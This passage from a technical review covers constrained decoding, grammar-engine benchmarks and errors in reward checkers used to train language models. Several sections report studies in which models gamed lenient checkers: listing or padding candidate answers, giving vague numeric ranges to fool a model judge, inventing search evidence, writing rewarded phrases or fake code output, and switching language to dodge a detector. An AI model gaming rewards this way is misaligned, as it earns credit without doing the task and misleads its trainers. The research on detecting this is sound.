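| llama.cpp | 0.06 s | 0.30 s | 29.08 ms |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 8.38 s | 46.57 ms |

These times cover the whole system, including the model. Guidance was faster per token than unconstrained generation because it fast-forwarded through fixed text. XGrammar did not work with llama.cpp, so Geng and colleagues compared it with Guidance on other software. On the same group of schemas, XGrammar took 0.20 seconds to compile and 65.51 milliseconds per token, while Guidance took 0.01 seconds and 44.21 milliseconds. The comparison covered only schemas that every engine could process, since engines that fail on difficult schemas would otherwise look faster. The benchmark is hosted in Guidance's own code repository, so it is not a neutral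 ranking.

In newer tests on function calls in two common formats, Linzhang Li and colleagues measured compilation times of about 10 milliseconds for XGrammar 2 and more than 1,000 for the original. In a full system, XGrammar 2 added at most 6% to the time needed without constraints. They also found that llguidance added about 0.25 milliseconds per token in one format and more than 1 millisecond in the other.

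Yongmin Li and colleagues obtained very different results in August 2026 on 1,000 JSON schemas. They measured only the time to compute a mask:

| Engine | Average time per mask |
|---|---|
| Parser Stack Classification (their own method) | About 0.002 ms |
| llguidance | About 0.07 ms |
| XGrammar, latest version | 26 to 54 ms, depending on the vocabulary |

XGrammar's developers report far lower figures for their own engine. On JSON schemas, Dong and colleagues measured less than 0.04 milliseconds for the original version, and Linzhang Li and colleagues measured about 0.13 milliseconds for XGrammar 2. The August test may have found higher figures because XGrammar 2 does extra work the first time it reaches a state, and the test had only about three sample outputs per schema. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because both teams used schemas from the same family of benchmarks.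 *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), whose experiments build on XGrammar 2, calls its overhead on JSON schemas negligible. Because the published figures differ so much, teams should time an engine on their own grammar before choosing it.

Reinforcement learning often uses the same answer format for every task, so a long compilation may be acceptable. Parser Stack Classification took 28 to 53 seconds to prepare an average JSON schema, but a training run with one fixed schema would do this only once. The time per mask matters more, because training generates many rollouts at once and each needs its own mask. At 0.07 milliseconds per mask, a single processor thread would need about 18 milliseconds per step for 256 simultaneous rollouts, slightly longer than the unconstrained model needed for one token in the January 2025 test. Yongmin Li and colleagues also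 found that faster masks helped more as the number of simultaneous outputs grew.

### What API providers promise

Many developers use constrained decoding through a structured-output mode, an API setting meant to make output conform to a supplied schema. OpenAI's guide, as of August 2026, says the model will always follow the schema, then lists exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, as of October 2026, says constrained decoding guarantees valid output, also with exceptions.

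| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | A separate `refusal` field contains the refusal | The stop reason is `refusal`, and the output may not match the schema |
| The output reaches the token limit | The output may be incomplete | The stop reason is `max_tokens`, and the output may be incomplete |
| The schema limits a number's range | Supported, except for fine-tuned models | Returns an error |
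| The schema refers to itself, as nested structures often do | Supported | Returns an error |
| The schema has optional fields | Not supported, but a required field may allow the value `null` | Up to 24 in one request |
| Order of fields | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones |

The mask ensures that some valid completion exists, but not that it fits within the remaining token limit, so the output can still be truncated. A reward checker should therefore read the stop reason before parsing the answer. Otherwise it may record a refusal or a truncated answer as a formatting error.

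Anthropic documents one exception that gives no warning. A value's capitalisation may differ from the schema, even when the schema lists the exact values allowed. If the permitted value is "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", and the response finishes normally. A checker that compares the exact text would reject this right answer, so Anthropic recommends ignoring case. This works only if no two permitted values differ just in their capitals.

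OpenAI and Anthropic both support only part of JSON Schema and return an error when a schema uses an unsupported feature. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 object properties and 10 levels of nesting. Anthropic rejects limits on string length and all limits on list length except a minimum of 0 or 1. It also stops compilation after 180 seconds and warns that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. At both companies, the first request with a new schema is slower because the schema must be compiled. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

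Anthropic applies the grammar to the model's direct output but not to its thinking, the reasoning that some models write separately before they answer. A schema field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, so Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

Other providers may enforce less of the schema. According to *Structured outputs*, Databricks limits schemas to 64 keys and does not enforce size limits on objects and arrays, or keywords such as `maxLength`. A checker that depends on the unenforced limits has to test them itself after parsing.

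## Which checker errors does a shared grammar remove?

A mask controls the form of an answer, so a shared grammar can prevent only the checker errors that come from form. The table sorts errors by cause, with examples from the rope task, in which each piece is 3/4 of a metre long. It applies when the grammar allows one answer field containing one fraction and the checker reads only that field.

| Cause of the error | Example | Effect of a shared grammar |
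|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | The model writes "three quarters of a metre" and no box | Removes it, unless the output stops early |
| Several candidate answers | `3/4 or 4/3` | Removes it |
| Unfamiliar notation | `\frac{3}{4}` | Removes it |
| Failed equivalence test | The checker treats `6/8` and 3/4 as different | Reduces it |
| Wrong reference answer | The stored answer is 4/3 | Leaves it |
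| Wrong value in valid form | The model works out 3/4 but writes `4/3` in the field | Leaves it |
| Right answer from bad reasoning | The model guesses `3/4` | Leaves it |

For some types of answer, a grammar can rule out responses that give more than one candidate. It can accept one fraction and reject two, but a free-text field for a city accepts "Paris or London" as well as "Paris". A schema that lists the permitted cities would solve this, but open questions often have no such list.

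A shared grammar makes equivalence tests easier because it specifies the type of value the checker will receive. The checker can then test fractions exactly, but it may still fail on general formulas.

Wrong reference answers are fairly common in some datasets. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward-checker errors, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors. Running the reference answers through the shared parser before training would catch malformed ones, but a wrong answer in the correct format, such as 4/3, would still pass.

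When the model puts the wrong value in the field, the checker scores the text correctly but penalises reasoning that may have been right. When a model guesses the right value, the checker also scores the text correctly but rewards an answer that wasn't reached by valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer with flawed reasoning is a false positive only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

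*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for matching the final answer encourage models to guess a result and then verify it, because this always earns more reward than giving up. It proposes a controlled training experiment as the next step to test this. Its standard prompt already requires the answer between two fixed markers, which helps a checker find the answer but has no bearing on how the model reached it.

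### Right answers rejected for their form

*TinyV* provides the largest count of these rejections. It covers 226,000 answers that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave to mathematics problems and that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, marked wrong. Two other language models re-marked the answers and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were right. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake.

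The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, which can be much higher than the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 problems correctly and the checker rejects 62 of those answers along with all 100 wrong ones, about 38% of the rejected answers are right, but the false-negative rate is only about 7%.

*TinyV* kept only responses with a boxed answer, so the count also leaves out answers that the checker could not find. Among the boxed answers, language differences caused the most rejections, followed by formatting and notation. The examples below come from *TinyV*'s seven categories, and the last column applies the distinctions made above.

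| Category | Reference answer | Model's answer | What would prevent the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | `1,3` | `1 \text{ and } 3` | A grammar that fixes the separator |
| Formatting | `N=n` | `n` | A grammar that excludes the prefix, applied to both answers |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | A grammar that allows only intervals |
| Numbers | 600/7 | 85.71 | A grammar that allows only fractions |
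| Symbols | A formula with πk | The same formula with nπ | A grammar that fixes the constant's name |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | The same pairs in another order | Code that ignores order |
| Expressions | (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | Code that compares formulas |

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without using any model outputs. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or changing the style of a fraction. Any rejection of such a rewrite is certainly a false negative, so nobody has to judge the answer. Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker's stated scope included that kind of input.

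| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation, 50.3% of failures |
| Cascade of text, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions, 52.0% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation, 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation, 74.1% |

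The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Some rejections had trivial causes. For example, a checker could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop at the end. A grammar that blocks the full stop would prevent this, but so would a line of code that removes it before the comparison. Xin's results therefore support better normalisation as much as constrained decoding.

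These percentages do not estimate how often checkers fail in practice, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. Xin also created 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare types such as sets and intervals. Without those answers, the acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moved slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A training system that gives crashes a reward of zero would penalise those correct answers without showing that the checker had failed. Xin therefore recommends reporting crashes separately from rejections.

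Xin found one kind of false positive that depended only on the size of the number. The cascade accepts a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none below that. A grammar would not block 10,001, which is a well-formed integer. But if the format declares the field an integer, the checker does not need a tolerance.

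Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based mathematics checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct model answers on average, while at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, the rejection rate for correct answers was 42% to 65%. The survey attributes many answer-checker errors to configuration, and notes that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

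### Rewards gained by listing answers

The clearest cases of models exploiting lenient extraction come from question answering with a search engine, where answers are often names or short phrases. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared three reward rules. Exact match requires the answer to equal the reference, while cover exact match requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the answer. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that belong to the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains:

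```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Under cover exact match, the model often wrote long answers that surrounded the right one with irrelevant material. *ZeroSearch* (2025) also reports overlong answers that raised the chance of including the correct one, and it switched to F1. The paper calls its original rule exact match, but true exact match would give such answers no reward, so the rule was probably closer to a containment test. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a recall reward led the model to pad its answers. A length penalty made the answers shorter, but the model then listed candidates within the limit.

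F1 reduces the reward for listing without removing it. Suppose that a model gives one single-word answer a 50% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. If it lists both words and nothing else, it includes the right one 90% of the time, with precision 1/2 and recall 1. The average rewards are:

| Reward rule | The model gives the likelier answer | The model lists both |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5 | 0 |
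| Cover exact match | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Exact match gives the right incentive here, but *R1-Searcher* reports that it produced worse test results than either alternative, and suggests that it was too strict for open-ended questions. A shared format could solve this for dates, numbers and option letters, because the model would know which form to use. It would help much less with names that have several accepted spellings.

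*MaskSearch* instead adopted a language model as its checker, which gave much better results than either word-matching reward. Models can exploit such checkers too. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a model that, after more than 500 training iterations, answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some language-model checkers gave this answer a high reward. An integer field would have forced the model to give a number.

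The model in *R1-Searcher* also sometimes wrote the tags that mark retrieved documents without first making a search query, and filled in the evidence itself. A grammar could prevent this by allowing only the search software to insert those tags.

Some tasks need a list, so their grammar must allow several entries. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a chemistry model for making the required software calls but did not penalise unnecessary ones. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.15, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering. Adding precision to the reward reduced the average to about three calls.

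*LongTraceRL* (2026) found a similar effect when it gave partial credit even when the final answer was wrong. This pushed the model towards listing plausible names from the source documents, and its average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. Every entry in such a list can be valid, so the scoring rule has to discourage padding.

Most of these cases involve rewards for including the right material somewhere, and ordinary mathematics checkers have a better record. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the rule-based checker resisted exploitation, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement of the same answers. The fine-tuned checker's rewards diverged from that judgement after about 450 iterations.

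### How error rates weaken the learning signal

A simple noise model shows what a designer gains by reducing each type of error. Let a be the checker's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate, and assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right.

1. A right answer receives a reward of 1 unless the checker wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − b.
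2. A wrong answer receives a reward only if the checker wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is a.
3. The average advantage of being right is therefore (1 − b) − a, or 1 − a − b.

With an error-free checker this advantage is 1. The same factor scales the whole training update. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let G be the change to the model's parameters that makes a given rollout more likely. The basic update is the average of reward times G. Given c, the average reward is a + (1 − a − b)c, so:

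```
E[reward × G] = a × E[G] + (1 − a − b) × E[c × G]
              = (1 − a − b) × E[c × G]
```

The first term disappears because the average of G over the model's own rollouts is zero. Probabilities must add up to 1, so giving every rollout the same reward can't make them all more likely. The remaining term is the update from an error-free checker, multiplied by 1 − a − b. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* derives the same factor and notes that changing the learning rate can compensate for it.

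Suppose a hypothetical checker has a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a false-negative rate of 0.30. It rewards 350 of 500 right answers and 10 of 500 wrong ones, so the factor is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. If a shared grammar cuts the false-negative rate to 0.05, the checker rewards 475 of the right answers. The factor rises to 0.93, which makes the average update 37% larger. Removing all the false positives as well would raise the factor only to 0.95.

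Many training methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of rollouts, which changes the factor slightly. If half the rollouts in a large group are right, the factor in the example is about 0.71 before the improvement and 0.93 after.

False negatives can leave a small group with no training signal. If the checker rejects the only right answer in a group of eight, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *TinyV* measured this early in training on difficult problems. Prime Verifier found no right answer for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when language models re-marked the rollouts.

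If 1 − a − b is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. If it is positive, the noise model predicts that training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that broadly fits this prediction. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on 500 MATH problems after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although 1 − a − b was still 0.4.

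The survey also cites a test on programming tasks in which false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did at the same value of the factor. With a factor of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives dominated, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

### Random and systematic errors

A checker that fails on a particular notation or accepts any answer containing the reference will do so every time. Although the noise model assumes that errors are random, these errors are systematic because they depend on some property of the output. The model being trained can learn to avoid that property or to produce it more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* explains that the set of wrong answers a checker accepts can stay fixed while the model learns to write them more often. A false-positive rate of 0.02 before training may therefore be much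 higher later.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors under controlled conditions. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately introduced errors into an accurate checker. One format-based version rejected right answers if the output contained `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX. Another rejected them if it was missing. After 500 training steps, they tested each model on 500 new problems:

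| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
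| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker rejected `\[`, the models stopped using it and then learnt the task almost as well as with an error-free checker. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the main effect of format-based false negatives as a delay. OLMo was an exception when the checker required `\[`, as its accuracy remained about nine points lower.

The systematic false positives did much more harm. A model that starts its output with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic, and it improves at first. But once nearly every rollout earns the reward, right and wrong answers receive the same score and learning stalls. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

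The word "python" had a worse effect because it led the models to write Python-like code and invent its output, which produced wrong answers that still earned the reward. Egashira and colleagues checked whether outputs containing a given phrase were more or less accurate than average at the start of training. Rewarding a common phrase usually led to a plateau if outputs containing it were more accurate, and to a collapse if they were less accurate.

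The initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer rewarded fewer wrong answers at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results. A checker error also does damage only if the model can find the wrong answers it accepts. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word did not affect it. *Wrong the Same Way* therefore recommends checking whether the model already gives, on many problems, the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

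Using an error-free checker at every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept writing the rewarded phrase.

The noise model shows a small gain from removing false positives, but this can understate the benefit of a shared grammar. Listing two answers is a systematic trick, and a grammar that allows only one value prevents it. Removing false negatives caused by formatting may matter less, because a model can often learn the checker's preferred format during training.

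That kind of adaptation has limits. Egashira and colleagues also rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models earned the reward with responses that a designer wouldn't want. If a checker rejects every answer in one subject area, the model can't earn the reward by changing format and gets no useful signal there.

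False negatives from a real checker also lowered final accuracy in *TinyV*. *TinyV* trained a small language model to review the answers that Prime Verifier rejected. With this second check, average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from a benchmark whose answers are hard to check. The model's accuracy on MATH rose by one point.

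### Solving a task and writing a readable answer

A single accuracy score does not show whether a model failed to solve the problem or failed to write the answer in a form the checker could read. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures with two measures. Task accuracy counts right answers in any recoverable format, while output accuracy counts only those inside valid JSON with the required fields.

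They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and on MATH. They also tested GPT-4o on GSM8K. The required JSON object had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. With a short handwritten prompt that described this format, several models produced right answers but no usable output:

| Model | Benchmark | Task accuracy | Output accuracy |
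|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 95.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 88.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH | 32.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 47.5% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Gemma wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of lines that mark the text between them as code, so the strict JSON parser rejected the whole response. A JSON grammar would have blocked the fence because it requires the output to start with a brace. But a documented rule that removes one surrounding fence would also work, without any guessing about the answer.

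Galeone and colleagues instead used AloLab, a system that reads a model's failed outputs and rewrites the prompt. AloLab added an instruction not to use a fence, and GPT-4o's output accuracy rose to 95.2%. The authors work for the company that developed AloLab, so they have an interest in this comparison. They also tried constrained decoding with a general JSON grammar on GSM8K for the three smaller models. The grammar enforced valid syntax but reduced task accuracy in several settings.

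Mathematical notation caused a different problem on MATH. JSON uses the backslash for its own escape codes, so a model has to double each backslash when it writes LaTeX inside a JSON string. With a single backslash, a command such as `\sqrt` makes the object invalid. The command `\times` causes no parsing error, but JSON reads `\t` as a tab, so the parser returns a tab followed by "imes".

Models can also add too many backslashes. Galeone and colleagues ran AloLab five times for Qwen on MATH, and in two of those runs Qwen wrote the box command with an extra backslash, which the checker did not recognise. Output accuracy was close to zero in both runs, although task accuracy was high. Across all five runs, output accuracy averaged 34.27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.83% to 47.71%.

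A general JSON grammar would not have fixed those two runs, because a JSON string may contain extra backslashes. The grammar also has to define the mathematical notation inside the string. For Llama 3.1 8B, AloLab reduced a related problem by dropping LaTeX from the answer field and asking for forms such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`. The share of valid JSON rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and output accuracy rose from 8.5% to 39.0%.

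In some failures with valid JSON, the reasoning field reached the right result but the answer field contained a different value. A language model acting as judge attributed 1.5% to 1.8% of AloLab's remaining failures to this mismatch. Searching the reasoning for the reference answer gave an estimate of 15% to 21%, but that search also counted cases in which the right number appeared only as an intermediate result. A checker that searched the reasoning to rescue mismatched answers would also accept those intermediate results as correct answers.

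## When can the decoder and the checker still disagree?

The decoder and the checker can disagree even when they share a schema, because two separate programs usually interpret it. A grammar engine turns the schema into masks, and the checker parses the finished text with an ordinary JSON library. The checker may also run a validator, a program that tests whether data fits a schema. A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same string differently, or when one accepts it and the other rejects it.

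Suppose the answer to the rope task is the object `{"num":3,"den":4}`, and the schema requires two integers, with `den` at least 1. The answer goes through seven stages before the checker can score it:

| Stage | Result in the rope task | How two readings can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Two required integer fields | The engine and the validator follow different versions of JSON Schema |
| Engine grammar | Rules for the permitted text | The engine drops a limit, such as the minimum for `den`, or adds one, such as a fixed field order |
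| Tokens | Pieces such as `{"`, `num` and `":` | The engine allows a token that spans several symbols without checking all of them |
| Text | The characters of the object | The output stops inside a multi-byte character, which the software replaces with a placeholder |
| Server output | The text that the API returns | The server removes a stop string or separates the reasoning from the answer in the wrong place |
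| Parsed object | Two named fields | JSON parsers treat repeated field names differently |
| Value | The fraction 3/4 | A parser rounds a long number |

The meaning of "integer" in JSON Schema depends on the version. Draft 4 does not count 4.0 as an integer, but Draft 6 and later versions do. Of the roughly 10,000 real schemas that Geng and colleagues collected, 4,097 declare Draft 4 and only 50 declare the 2020-12 version, which the team used to validate outputs.

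The effect on the reward depends on how the two programs differ:

- If the decoder allows text that the checker rejects, a right answer can earn nothing.
- If both programs accept the text but extract different values, a right answer can lose its reward or a wrong one can gain it.
- If the decoder blocks text that the checker would accept, the model has to write something else. This is harmless if the model writes the same value in another form. If it writes a different value, the logs show an ordinary wrong answer and no formatting error.

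### Parse tree differentials

Security researchers can find such disagreements with a parse tree differential attack. As Sassaman and colleagues define it, the tester gives two implementations of the same specification the same input and starting conditions, writes out what each has parsed as a tree, and lists the differences. In their notation, a source encodes a message M with a function E, and the destination decodes it with a function D. An attacker looks for messages where D(E(M)) ≠ M.

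Differentials are also classified by how many formats are involved. A zeroth-order differential involves one format, while a first-order differential arises when software translates one format into another. LaTeX inside a JSON string can cause a first-order differential because the JSON parser and the program that reads the mathematics interpret backslashes differently.

Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, analysed the causes of 18 cases, including one in Android. An Android app is an archive of files, which one parser, written in Java, verified and another, written in C++, extracted. Each file in the archive has a header, a name, an optional extra field and then the data. The header gives the length of the extra field as a 16-bit number.

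The C++ parser read this length as a number from 0 to 65,535. The Java parser read it as a signed number, so large values became negative. If an attacker set the length to 65,533, the two parsers found different data:

1. The extractor skipped 65,533 bytes after the name and reached a malicious program.
2. The verifier read the length as −3 and stepped back three bytes, into the end of the name `classes.dex`.
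3. Android program files begin with the letters "dex", so the verifier found what looked like the start of a program. The attacker had put the rest of a harmless program in the extra field.

The verifier therefore approved one program while the phone extracted another. A training system has the same weakness if it uses one program to validate an answer and another to score it.

Comparing trees does not reveal every disagreement. Ali and Smith describe a flaw in GitLab, a platform for hosting code, where a proxy server and the server behind it parsed a request the same way, but only the second server acted on a header that changed the request's type. Reward checkers can fail similarly if two programs both extract the option letter B but list the options in different orders.

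### How faithfully engines follow a schema

Geng and colleagues ran four grammar engines on the JSON Schema Test Suite, which the developers of JSON Schema wrote to test validators. Most of its 45 categories cover one keyword, such as `required`. The team used 43 categories, leaving out tests of string formats and tests that needed files from the Internet.

Each test case contains one schema and several JSON values, some valid and some invalid. The test program wrote each value as text, split it into tokens, and gave the tokens to the engine one at a time, as if a model had chosen them. To pass, an engine had to allow every valid value and block every invalid one. An engine that allows an invalid value is under-constrained, the opposite of over-constrained.

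The table counts the categories in which each failure occurred at least once:

| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schema did not compile | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar compiled nearly all schemas but often failed to enforce them. Guidance more often refused a schema it could not handle. A refusal is safer for training because the designer sees it before the run starts. The low under-constrained counts for Outlines and llama.cpp are less impressive than they look, because a schema that fails to compile cannot be counted as under-constrained.

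The counts also don't show how many cases failed within a category. Guidance passed every case in 13 categories, llama.cpp and XGrammar in one each, and Outlines in none. The test also wrote each value in only one way, using Python's standard JSON writer, so it did not try repeated field names, different whitespace or alternative spellings of a character.

On real schemas, the results depended heavily on complexity. Geng and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for one output per schema. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how many led to a valid output:

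| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Large GitHub schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The large schemas have between 100 and 500 fields. OpenAI's system ran on OpenAI's own model, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. Runs also counted as failures if compilation or generation took more than 40 seconds, which explains much of Outlines' poor result. Most answer formats for reward checkers are closer to the function calls, where every open-source engine did well.

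These figures can still overstate how much an engine enforces, because a model may follow a rule it sees in the prompt's schema even when the engine ignores that rule. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so a missing constraint that was harmless at the start of a run may cause problems later.

### What newer versions still get wrong

The engines in that test date from November and December 2024. Picard's later comparison, *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, covers llguidance 1.6.1, XGrammar 0.1.32 and dotjson 0.0.49. Picard works for .txt, the company that makes dotjson.

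Picard compared the engines' masks at 431,966 positions in texts for 5,047 schemas. Where the engines disagreed about a token, the test let an engine that allowed it finish the text, then validated the result. If the result was valid, the other engines had wrongly blocked the token. If it was invalid, the engine that finished the text had wrongly allowed something.

| Engine | Schemas that failed to compile | Tokens wrongly allowed | Tokens wrongly blocked |
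|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

One position can contribute thousands of tokens, so these figures are not counts of broken outputs. Picard also excluded 3.4 to 5.1 million disagreements per engine as deliberate design choices, and .txt decided which ones qualified. The method detects only disagreements, so it misses any error that all three engines share. dotjson may therefore still have errors despite its zeros. XGrammar's tendency to allow too much does match what Geng and colleagues found.

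Picard argues that wrongly blocked tokens reduce accuracy. On one set of function-calling tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 78.2% without constraints, 75.3% with llguidance and 75.8% with XGrammar. But XGrammar scored about the same as llguidance despite blocking far fewer valid tokens, so the number of valid tokens blocked does not explain the loss by itself.

In another post, .txt describes a schema that asks for a date and adds the pattern `^2026`, so the text has to begin with 2026. According to the company, XGrammar ignores the pattern and allows any date. The company competes with XGrammar, and it is unclear from the post which version this applies to.

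Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave XGrammar 0.2.8, in strict mode, 305 schemas that their own system, DConstrain, had refused to compile. XGrammar compiled 298. In a limited search, they found 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted a complete JSON text that the original schema rejects. One validator confirmed all 124 cases, and a second confirmed 104. The same texts exposed violations for 123 schemas in the older version 0.1.27.

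These 305 schemas are unusually difficult, so 124 out of 305 is not an estimate of XGrammar's general error rate. The test also covered only whether XGrammar would accept a text, not how likely a model is to write it. But the search was limited, so more of the schemas may have the same problem.

Of the 124 cases, 43 came from schemas that DConstrain had rejected because of `oneOf`. This keyword lists several alternatives, called branches, and requires a value to match exactly one. Cao and colleagues give an example with five branches:

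```
{"oneOf": [{"type": "integer"}, {"type": "string"},
           {"type": "number"}, {"type": "boolean"},
           {"type": "null"}]}
```

In JSON Schema, every integer is also a number. A grammar that simply joins the branches with "or" ignores the overlap:

| Value | Matching branches | Valid under the schema? | Allowed by the "or" grammar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0.5` | number | Yes | Yes |
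| `"0"` | string | Yes | Yes |
| `0` | integer and number | No | Yes |

The schema therefore forbids every integer, which its author probably didn't intend. If a model in training correctly answers 12, XGrammar allows the answer, but a checker rejects it if it runs a validator and accepts it otherwise. The designer can fix this by using `anyOf`, which requires at least one match, or by deleting the integer branch.

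An exact translation of two branches A and B has to allow "A but not B" and "B but not A". This is straightforward with finite automata, because a program can run both at once and accept when exactly one accepts. No general construction exists for context-free grammars, because the strings that two such grammars share may not have a context-free grammar. DConstrain rejects a schema if it cannot prove that the branches never overlap.

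The other 81 cases came from schemas with `allOf`, which requires a value to match every branch and raises the same difficulty. In one, the schema requires an object, but XGrammar accepts the number 0.

### What JSON itself leaves open

An engine can enforce a schema perfectly and still allow text that JSON parsers read differently.

The decoder and the checker can disagree when a field name is repeated, as in `{"answer":"4/3","answer":"3/4"}`. The JSON specification recommends unique names within an object but, as Ali and Smith point out, does not require them. Python's standard parser keeps the last value, while other parsers keep the first or reject the object. In the rope task, the same response could earn the reward from one checker but not from another. A separate program that screens the answer before scoring may also read a different value from the one that earns the reward.

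A grammar that lists each field once excludes repeats, but if it also allows extra fields, it may accept any string as a name, including a second "answer". Comparing the names as raw text would miss some repeats, because `"\u0061nswer"` also means "answer" (`\u0061` is JSON's escape code for the letter a). The designer can forbid extra fields in the schema and make the checker decode escape codes before it looks for repeated names to reject.

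JSON also sets no limit on the length of a number. Many parsers store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³. These parsers read 2⁵³ + 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,993, as 9,007,199,254,740,992.

- If the parser rounds both the answer and the reference, a wrong answer ending in 992 matches a reference ending in 993.
- If the checker stores the reference exactly and rounds only the answer, a right answer ending in 993 fails.

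Python keeps integers exact but rounds numbers that contain a decimal point or an exponent. It reads both `1e400` and `1e500` as infinity, so they compare as equal. A designer can avoid these errors by limiting the number of digits or storing long numbers as strings and converting them with exact arithmetic.

The same text can also be written in more than one way. A model can write the name Malmö with the character ö or with the escape `\u00f6`, and a JSON parser returns the same string for both. A checker that searches the raw text for "Malmö" rejects the escaped version. A third spelling uses an ordinary o followed by a separate mark for the two dots. It looks identical on screen, but a JSON parser returns a different string. To match it, the checker has to apply Unicode normalisation, a standard procedure that converts such variants to one form.

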